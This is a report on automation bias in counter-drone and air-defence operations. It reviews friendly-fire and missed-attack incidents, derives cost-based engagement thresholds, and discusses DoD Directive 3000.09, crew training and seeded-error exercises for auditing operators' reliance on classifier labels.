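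The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an unusual number of faults:

- The ship's IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment. It was not working properly that night, and the people on watch did not know.
- The data link that shares aircraft positions between ships and aircraft had repeatedly dropped out in the preceding days and hours.
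- The ship had restricted its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored full coverage only shortly before the engagements.
- The radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power in 2003, but this time the fault was in the ship's own IFF equipment. With either fault, the operator sees no friendly reply, just as with an enemy missile. A crew that knows its IFF is faulty can disregard the missing reply, but Gettysburg's crew had no reason to. When a track has not replied, a console should therefore show beside it whether the console's own IFF equipment is working, as Doroftei and colleagues recommend for wind and visibility.

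The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him, even allowing for the equipment problems, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the air strikes from which aircraft were returning that night. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody on board challenged the identification firmly enough.

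The published accounts do not make clear how long the captain had to decide. Marine Corps Times (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that the battle watch captain, an officer supervising the engagement, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. An order within the first minute might have prevented the second launch.

Whether this was a commission error depends on who first identified the jets as missiles. If the software did, the crew followed a false cue. If a person did, working from a track with no IFF reply, the crew filled a gap in the console's data with its own judgment. It is unclear from press accounts which happened. The case is a second warning about the Navy's preference for human judgment, which Kahn and colleagues contrast with the Army's trust in Patriot, because several people handled the track before the missile was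 fired and all of them worked from the same incomplete information.

### Tower 22, 2024

On 28 January 2024, the crew at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, mistakenly took no action against an attack drone. It hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

The first explanation came a day later, when Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted two unnamed officials who said the crew might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time. The following week a defence official told The Washington Post, in a report republished by UAS Vision, that the base had probably not detected the drone at all because it flew so low.

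The Army's investigation replaced both versions. The Post obtained a copy under freedom-of-information law, and Stars and Stripes (2025) carried the Post's account. At 5:30 a.m. the crew were watching the friendly drone finish its flight. A minute later the screen showed an alert for an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew and the base's powerful camera stayed on the friendly drone as it landed, and the explosion came at 5:35.

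The radar had therefore detected something, and investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The soldiers said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, but they remembered two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. The friendly drone may have distracted them, but in the published account nobody confused it with the attacking drone. The attackers may also have timed the strike for the friendly drone's landing.

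Mistaking the drone for a friendly one would be a reason to improve identification, and failing to detect it would be a reason to improve radar. The Army found instead that nobody had followed up on an alert. The crew were tired, on a 12-hour night shift, and did not feel "fully empowered" to make important decisions because an enlisted leader, not an officer, was in charge. A base that had bought equipment because of the first two reports could have had the same failure again.

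The crew had about four minutes, three times the 75 seconds in the earlier time budget for a drone at 20 m/s. They could have told people to take cover before deciding whose the object was. Ninety minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned that militias were openly discussing an attack. A false alarm at dawn would have meant some lost sleep, so even a small chance of an attack would have justified sounding the alarm.

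Of the four outcomes, this case is closest to the rejection of a correct cue. It was not strictly an omission error, because the system did give a cue. "Algorithm aversion" is a poor description, since there is no sign that the crew distrusted the radar. If they never noticed the alert, they did not reject it. If they noticed it and dismissed the object as a bird, they misclassified the object themselves, because this radar could not tell drones from anything else.

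Army Central, the regional headquarters, had also limited what the crew could do. Four months before the attack, it refused the base a better radar and a system that could shoot drones down. The Army withheld more than half of the investigation's 4,500 pages from the public.

### Three friendly drones

In the remaining cases, forces fired on drones belonging to their own side or an ally. A classifier label of "drone" would have been correct each time, but the forces were wrong about whose drone it was.

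**The frigate Hessen.** On 27 February 2024 this German warship, newly arrived in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9, a large surveillance drone. Both missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the drone was flying with its transponder off and that the ship had first asked nearby allies about it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not easily make such a check. Hessen's crew apparently made it and still fired, perhaps because the question never reached whoever was flying the drone, in which case denials from the allies it did ask would not have ruled out a friendly aircraft.

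Sprenger's report does not cover what the ship's consoles displayed or how long the crew had to decide. American and EU officials were reviewing the incident at the time. Nobody can tell whether the crew followed a false cue or reached the wrong conclusion on its own without knowing whether software had marked the track as hostile.

**The Switchblade 600.** News emerged in January 2026 that a Ukrainian crew flying interceptor drones had destroyed one of their own side's Switchblade 600s, an American-made attack drone, after mistaking it for a Russian V2U. The account comes from Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare who published a video of the interception, as reported by Novyny Donbasu. He said that Ukrainian jamming cut the Switchblade's control link after it set off towards a target. It then flew to a fallback point and circled near Ukrainian positions,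 where a monitoring system marked it as hostile.

Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a textbook commission error, because the crew acted on a wrong "hostile" mark. Beskrestnov says that interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target, that commanders press them for immediate results, and that different types of drone often look alike. The interceptor's camera was therefore a poor second check. Ukrainian jamming had also caused the behaviour that looked hostile. A rule that treats an unresponsive drone circling overhead as an enemy will misidentify friendly drones wherever friendly jammers are operating.

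All of this comes from one expert. Novyny Donbasu does not explain whether the monitoring system applied the mark automatically or a person entered it. If a person entered it, the interceptor crew trusted a colleague's judgment displayed on a screen.

On 26 February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down what officials called a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, according to members of Congress quoted by Funk and Toropin (2026). A US official said it had been "operating within military airspace" (Quesada, 2026). Three Democratic members of the House criticised a lack of coordination between the agencies (The War Zone, 2026).

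Those first reports leave out what the operators saw, how long they had, and whether any software labeled the drone a threat. "Seemingly threatening" could describe a label on a screen or a soldier's opinion. It is confirmed that the military destroyed a friendly drone by mistake, but not that anyone followed a false cue. Shared flight plans between the two agencies would have shown who owned the drone, however the threat was judged.

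Earlier that month, CBP had itself fired a laser near Fort Bliss, also in Texas. Its staff believed they were targeting a drug cartel's drone, but The War Zone cites several reports that the object was a Mylar party balloon. Accounts differ on whether the laser hit it, and OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says that it did not hit a target. If the object was a balloon, the staff were wrong about what it was as well as who owned it.

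### What the public cases leave out

In five of these six incidents a crew fired at something that was not an enemy, and in one a crew failed to react to an attack. This ratio does not show how common each error is, because wrongful engagements are more likely to be discovered. A destroyed drone or aircraft leaves wreckage and has an owner who wants to know what happened. If an operator dismisses a real surveillance drone as a gull and it flies home with its pictures, no one learns of the mistake.

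The right decisions are even harder to find. At the example site, the classifier falsely labels about 18,000 tracks a year as drones. Suppose the operators there jam two friendly drones in a year, and operators at another site, with only 100 false labels a year, also jam two. Newspapers would report two mistakes at each site, and readers could not tell from the reports alone that the first crew acted on one false label in 9,000 and the second on one in 50.

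Even when the total number of engagements is known, the error rate can mislead if the occasion was chosen because something went wrong. Published accounts name six targets that the strike group engaged on the night of the Gettysburg incident: two cruise missiles, two attack drones and two friendly jets. A third of those engagements were mistakes, but the night was chosen because of them, and more than 30 American warships had taken part in the same campaign over two years. The 2003 Patriot record is better evidence because it covers every engagement in its campaign.

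A few correct or harmless decisions do become public, mostly because they happened alongside a disaster. On the morning Vincennes shot down the airliner, the frigate USS Sides was also tracking it and had locked on with a fire-control radar. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, Sides identified the aircraft as non-hostile and turned its attention elsewhere seconds before Vincennes fired. Sides was not itself fighting gunboats, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it shows that a crew could judge that track correctly in the time available. According to an article reposted by Ubiratã Online, the Gettysburg inquiry disclosed that the cruiser had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but held its fire. Without the loss of the first jet, that near miss would probably have stayed unknown outside the Navy.

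Accounts of the failures change, sometimes for years. Early reports on Tower 22 gave two different causes, and the investigation found a third. In his first public statement on Flight 655, Crowe said the airliner was diving, outside its air corridor and at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted him. The news reports from Texas and the Red Sea may prove no more accurate, so a designer should not base a rule on their details.

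Ukrainian troops may be destroying a very large number of their own drones. A manager at a Ukrainian drone maker told Business Insider that friendly fire and friendly jamming are among the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but the number of drones lost this way is unclear, according to UNIAN. Soldiers sometimes choose to shoot or jam every drone that comes near them, because they have no time to ask whose it is when it is less than 100 metres away, and they would rather lose one of their own than be hit. Any count of destroyed friendly drones would therefore mix these deliberate choices with misjudgments like the Switchblade case.

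## Setting rules, training crews and checking their reliance

When a crew has only seconds to act, other people must decide in advance how sure it must be before it fires. They must also teach the crew where the console makes mistakes and test whether the crew notices them.

### How sure is sure enough

Let $p$ be the chance that a track is hostile. If the crew fires, it makes a mistake with probability $1-p$, and the cost of a wrong engagement is $W$. If it holds fire, it makes a mistake with probability $p$, and the cost of a miss is $M$. Firing is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

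$$(1-p)\,W < p\,M$$

Solving for $p$ gives the action threshold:

$$p > p^* = \frac{W}{W+M}$$

The threshold for firing depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a commander judges that letting a hostile drone through is four times as bad as shooting at something harmless, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or a 20% probability that the target is hostile.

The radar track that scored 0.90 at the example site has a 3.9% chance of being hostile. If a wrong engagement counts as a loss of 1, firing at the track has an expected loss of about 0.96 and ignoring it has an expected loss of about 0.16. Checking first is better than either. Suppose the camera shows for certain whether the object is a drone, and the operator then looks for an identity signal. On the earlier figures, a drone without a signal has a 61% chance of being hostile and a drone with one has a 2% chance. If the operator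 fires only at a drone without a signal, the expected loss falls to about 0.03, not counting the check itself. The check is worth making if the loss from the delay is less than about an eighth of the loss from a wrong engagement, and the loss from a few seconds of camera time is far smaller than that.

Urgency can make firing feel justified, but if there is no time for the check, the chance stays at 3.9% and the threshold at 20%. An operator with five seconds left should therefore hold fire and use the time to warn people in the object's path.

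The threshold also depends on the weapon. If an interceptor stops only half the drones it is fired at, firing prevents only half the harm, so $M$ counts for half and the threshold rises to 33%. If jamming the wrong drone does half as much damage as shooting it down, a jammer that always works has a threshold of 11%, so a site with both weapons needs a separate threshold for each.

### Turning the threshold into permitted actions

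An operator cannot do these sums with 40 seconds left, so the site has to do them in advance. The table below is for an ordinary day at the example site, where drones are 2% of tracks and one drone in four is hostile. It assumes a military base where the operator may engage, costs of 1 and 4, and scores that the maker calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of drones and other objects.

"Time left" is the time until the last moment an order to engage would still work. Twenty seconds allows 10 seconds for the camera and 10 to look at the picture, the identity signals and the flight plans.

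| Label and evidence | Confidence score | Chance of being hostile | 20 seconds or more left | Less than 20 seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" | Any | Under 1% | Leave it, but turn the camera onto it if its speed or course does not suit a bird | Leave it |
| "Unknown", not yet assessed | None | About 0.5% | Turn the camera onto it | Warn people in its path and hold fire |
| "Drone", radar only | Below 0.99 | Up to 17% | Turn the camera onto it, then check signals and flight plans | Warn people in its path and hold fire |
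| "Drone", radar only | 0.99 or above | 17% to 25% | Make the same checks and aim the weapon, with firing locked | Warn people and fire only on the commander's order |
| Drone seen on camera, with a valid identity signal | Any | About 2% | Leave it and contact the pilot | Leave it |
| Drone seen on camera, with no signal and no flight plan | Any | About 61% or more | Engage if no friendly aircraft is near | Engage if no friendly aircraft is near |
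| "Hostile", set by a rule in the software | Any | Depends on the evidence behind the rule | Check something that the rule did not use | Follow the row that matches the evidence |

Under this table, the operator responds to a hostile label by looking at the evidence behind it. The label does not by itself permit anyone to fire, unlike Patriot's anti-radiation label in 2003.

In the row for radar scores of 0.99 or above, the chance that a track is a hostile drone can fall on either side of the threshold. At a score of 0.995, it is 20% if drones are 2% of tracks and 17% if they are 1%. The estimate of the base rate is probably too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 2%, so the decision goes to someone with more authority.

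The site needs a second table for use during an attack. If half the tracks are drones and nine in ten of those are hostile, a score of 0.90 means an 81% chance that the track is hostile, and a crew could reasonably fire based on the label alone. The commander should decide when the second table applies and set a time for it to expire.

### Whether anyone can fix the costs in advance

The obvious objection is that nobody can know beforehand how much harm these mistakes will do. A missed drone may take an unwanted photograph or kill three soldiers, and a mistaken engagement may hit a gull, a police drone or a crewed jet. Some people would also refuse to measure lives and equipment on the same scale.

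A crew that fires at some tracks and not at others is already weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a wrong engagement. If it fires at a track with a 20% chance of being hostile and holds fire at 10%, it is treating a miss as between four and nine times as bad as a wrong engagement. Without a written rule, that ratio changes from one shift to the next, and nobody can challenge it until after an accident.

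The exact ratio often makes no difference either. If commanders agree only that a miss is between two and 20 times as bad, the threshold is between 5% and 33%. The track with a 3.9% chance is below that range, and the drone with a 61% chance is above it. The ratio matters only in cases such as a drone seen on camera with nothing else known about it, at 25%, and a person with authority should decide those.

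The objection is stronger where people are asleep near the fence. If a miss is more than 25 times as bad as a wrong engagement, firing at the 3.9% track does less expected harm than holding fire when no check is possible. A commander who compares three deaths with one lost quadcopter would choose a far higher ratio, and the crew would then fire at dozens of harmless objects a day. That comparison understates the harm of a wrong engagement, because interceptors run out and fall on roofs, jamming can disturb airliners, and the object is occasionally a crewed aircraft. A site near an air route therefore needs a higher $W$, and probably a flat ban on firing until someone has ruled out a crewed aircraft.

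Experience could improve the estimates if headquarters recorded both kinds of mistake. The Pentagon now formally records one. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum dated 5 November 2026 tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401. The memorandum covers slow approvals for buying and fielding equipment, not a crew's decision about a single track. But if headquarters counts delays and does not count friendly drones destroyed, commanders will have better evidence about $M$ than about $W$, and their thresholds may gradually fall.

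### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US military sites also have to follow the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which covers weapons that can select or engage targets with some autonomy. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot, since a commander's advance order may also count as judgment.

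The directive is more specific about the screen, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The screen must also give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen that met the first requirement would have shown the tactical director in 2003 that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended must break off or prompt the operator again.

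The heads of the military departments must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and procedures well enough to exercise that judgment. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy action against it. The directive sets no pass mark, so a department could certify a crew that had never seen the console mislabel a track.

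Autonomous weapons usually need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Two exemptions matter for counter-drone systems. One covers supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The other covers non-lethal autonomous weapons that do not physically strike the target, which would probably include an automatic jammer. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements on judgment, screens and training.

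The directive dates from 25 January 2023 and may soon be replaced. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the update as a rewrite. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone writing site rules should first check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 one.

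By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. *What is Human in Judgment* quotes its recommendation that states train people who use military AI "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration lets each state decide how to do this.

### What the Army tried after 2003

In October 2004, after the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory recommended that the Army redesign the division of work so that crews, not the software, decided whether to fire. The team also recommended reconsidering how much expertise a Patriot crew needs.

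In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) use the term "positive human control" for firing decisions that come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation.

Hawley and colleagues chose the word "expertise" deliberately. A crew can learn a drill by repetition, but expertise means being able to think through situations the drill does not cover. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended that simulators include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues also list common training faults, such as moving everyone on at the same pace whether or not they have mastered the last step, setting vague standards, giving little feedback, and letting people play freely in a simulator when they need to practise a particular skill.

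Hawley's *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (2008) covers a three-year effort to carry out some of the recommendations. The work continued, and Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reviews five years of it.

The clearest result was a new control setting called Weapon Safe, which the Army added to replace the launcher standby that had failed in the F/A-18 case. Under this setting, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. The team was mildly surprised by how much extra training this took. The new control changed the procedures, which crews then had to learn.

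Training proved harder to change. Before the 2006 test of Patriot's new software, the test unit spent months preparing and completed the scheduled events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required performance, according to Hawley. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more than the current training standard provided to use the software. Hawley writes that this conclusion was mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

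The team then worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a better way to train crews. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit trained with simulators, new lessons and expert crew members as instructors. The training was built around deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat a specific skill at the edge of their ability and get immediate feedback. Hawley reports that the training worked well and that the unit liked it, but he gives no scores and was judging his own team's project.

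Units could afterwards order extra simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Hawley blames this on habit and the personnel system. Research suggests that operators need several years of full-time work to become properly competent, and the Army often moves them before then. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, later reported that a Patriot test had required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

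A counter-drone programme could easily repeat this, since simulators are simpler to buy than experienced instructors and longer postings. A contract for a new console should pay for both. The unit should keep a crew off the console until the crew meets a stated standard, however many course hours it has completed.

### Practising with a console that fails

Letting trainees see automation fail seems to work better than telling them that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who met wrong diagnoses during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice than the others did, but they still did not check everything. People who followed a wrong diagnosis in the test tended to have checked little.

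The kind of failure people experience in training matters too. In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. One group's aid worked perfectly, another's misdiagnosed faults, and the third's failed to detect them. A week later, all three groups returned for a test that included both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were especially likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The groups had different levels of trust after training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

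Both experiments were small, and no participant faced an approaching drone. They still suggest that practice at finding drones the console missed does not by itself prepare a crew for false alarms, such as a gull labelled "drone". The differences in trust faded, which is a reason to hold short, regular refreshers instead of relying on one memorable lesson.

If every exercise is built around a wrong label, operators may learn to reject labels in general. Exercises should therefore also include correct labels that look wrong, and the instructor should reveal each object's true identity straight after the operator's decision. Operators on a real site seldom learn what an object was, so the simulator may be the only place where they can find out how often their doubts are justified.

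In the United States, the military opened a joint counter-drone school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and the FBI opened a centre in Huntsville, Alabama, in 2025 to train state and local police. General courses like these cannot cover the faults of every console at every site, so each unit also has to practise with its own software and with the birds and flight schedules at its site.

### Exercises with seeded errors

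To find out whether training has worked, an evaluator can hide known errors among ordinary tracks in an exercise. Three kinds are needed:

- **Wrong labels**, such as a gull labelled "drone, 0.97" or a police drone labelled "hostile", to test for commission errors.
- **Missing cues**, such as a quadcopter that is visible in the raw camera picture but triggers no alert, to test for omission errors.
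- **Correct labels that look implausible**, such as "drone" on a slow track that drifts downwind among gulls and gives only a blurred picture, to test for algorithm aversion.

An exercise with wrong labels alone would give a perfect score to a crew that rejected everything.

Suppose a crew faces 75 wrong labels and follows none of them. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is $r$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without an error is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible is the one for which this chance is 5%:

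$$(1-r)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 75 trials, $r$ is 3.9%, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the crew follows fewer than about 4% of such labels. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get nearly the same answer. The table shows how quickly the claim weakens with fewer trials or a few errors.

| Wrong labels shown | Wrong labels followed | Rate the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence |
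|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Above 26% |
| 20 | 0 | Above 14% |
| 75 | 0 | Above 4% |
| 75 | 1 | Above 6% |
| 75 | 3 | Above 10% |
| 300 | 0 | Above 1% |

A site that wants the same assurance about missing cues and implausible labels needs 75 trials of each, which brings the total to 225. It can divide the trials among a crew, but the result then applies to the crew as a whole. If 15 operators each see five wrong labels and nobody follows one, the crew's rate of following wrong labels is below 4%, but any one operator's could be as high as 45%.

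The trials also have to be separate cases. Five clips from one gull's flight are closer to one trial than to five. The 4% applies only to the kinds of error that the evaluator thought of, so a test made up of gulls doesn't measure errors involving balloons.

Crews are also likely to do better in an exercise than on a quiet night because they expect trouble. At the example site, the classifier labels about 932 tracks a day as something other than a drone, and about one of them is a drone. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 70,000 such tracks to collect 75 trials of this error. Any practical exercise has to make the error far more common, so crews will probably catch it more often than they would in normal operation.

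One way round this is to insert test tracks into ordinary shifts, much as airport security software projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Test tracks are riskier on a console that controls a weapon, and the worst outcome would be an operator dismissing a real attack as another test. The software would have to block firing at test tracks and tell the operator within seconds that the track was a test. Supervisors should also stop the tests whenever a real unknown track is approaching, because the Tower 22 crew had their camera on one drone when another hit the base.

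### Signs of trouble in the logs

Between exercises, a supervisor can look for patterns in the console's records to help decide which shifts to examine, though these patterns cannot prove that an operator was wrong.

| Pattern in the log | Why it is worrying | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts a label in under a second | That is too short to read the label and look at a picture | The operator was already watching the track when the label appeared |
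| The acceptance rate is the same at every confidence level | Neither the score nor the evidence seems to affect the decision | All the scores fell in a narrow range |
| The operator accepts labels without opening the camera picture | Nobody is checking the label | The camera was busy or there was fog |
| Decisions get faster and acceptance rises towards the end of a shift | The operator may be tired | The later tracks were easier |
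| The operator dismisses many alerts in quick succession | A real drone could be among them | One flock of birds set off all the alerts |

The second pattern is easy to miss because each decision looks reasonable on its own. Suppose an operator accepts 94 of 100 "drone" labels scored about 0.90, and 95 of 100 scored about 0.999. At the example site, about 16 of the objects in the lower-scored group are drones, compared with about 95 in the higher-scored group. The operator has accepted at least about 78 false labels in the lower-scored group, but the overall acceptance rate of 94.5% could look like appropriate trust in a good classifier.

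A log can show these patterns only if it records when the label appeared, when the operator opened each piece of evidence, and when the operator decided. Doroftei and colleagues recommend a single timeline of system and operator actions, with sensor recordings that a supervisor can replay in sync with it. Operators in the European trials also used replay during their shifts. Replaying the last 15 to 30 seconds helped them catch near misses and find a track again after it had passed behind something.

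Doroftei and colleagues also propose that dismissing an alert should create an entry explaining why. This is a good rule, but operators should also have to give a reason for accepting a label. Otherwise, accepting is less work and safer for their careers. A console could ask for a one-tap reason in both cases, such as "seen on camera", "matches flight plan" or "no time to check". If "no time to check" were the most common reason for accepting labels in a given week, the commander would know that the site needs earlier detection or a stricter rule.

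If operators expect punishment for slow or unusual decisions, they will learn to make their logs look right, for example by opening the camera picture for two seconds without looking at it. Supervisors will get more accurate records if they use patterns in the logs to choose replays for training and reserve discipline for deliberate breaches.

Someone also has to be responsible for this work once the system is in service. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials from ten Pentagon AI projects about monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

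Monitoring of a counter-drone console has to restart with every software update. A new classifier makes different mistakes, so the 75 clean trials apply only to the old version, and the crew's experience of when to doubt the label may also be out of date. The site should recalculate its table of permitted actions, repeat the seeded exercise, and compare the new logs with the old ones before it lets the crew engage targets based on the new labels.
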